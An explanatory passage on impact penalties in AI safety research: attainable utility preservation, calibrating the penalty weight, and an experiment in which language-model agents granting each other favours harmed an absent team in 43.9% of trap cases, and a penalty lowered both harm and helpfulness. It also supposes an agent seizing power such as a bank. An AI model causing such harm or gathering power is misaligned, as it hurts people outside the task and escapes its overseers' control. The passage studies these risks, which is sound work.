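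According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), developers often keep a language model close to its pretrained version during later training. This safeguard restricts the model's behaviour without comparing two future worlds, so it avoids the problem of chaos. But a small change in behaviour can still have large consequences, such as when a single altered command deletes a database.

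Another approach measures what the AI could achieve instead of the state of the world. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that substantially change an agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. This penalty should be less sensitive to butterfly effects, since rearranging next month's weather gives an agent little extra power, while seizing a bank gives it a lot. The choice of goals still matters, because an agent's ability to produce one exact arrangement of air molecules would be as unstable as the molecules themselves.

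*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method and addresses how to choose μ, the weight of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned against starting with a large μ and lowering it until the AI does something useful. The AI might do nothing through a million reductions and then become dangerous at the next, with no safe setting in between. The 2026 method adjusts the weight while the system is running and gives formal guarantees on how often the system violates the limits. The guarantees apply only to what the designers choose to score, so the designers still have to decide which variables to use.

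*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a much narrower penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another. Some of the favours were traps that could harm a team that wasn't present. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in these cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of those who asked for help fell by the same amount.

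The experiment also included automatic feedback on errors that the agents' changes caused elsewhere in the software. One version identified the exact code that made a test fail. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours but do so more safely.

The result of a software test is close to an ideal variable for an impact penalty. Digital circuits suppress small electrical disturbances, so air movements in the server room normally don't change whether the same code passes. A failure also matters to the people who rely on the code. But a test detects only the kinds of damage its author thought of, and few things people value outside software have a comparable test.
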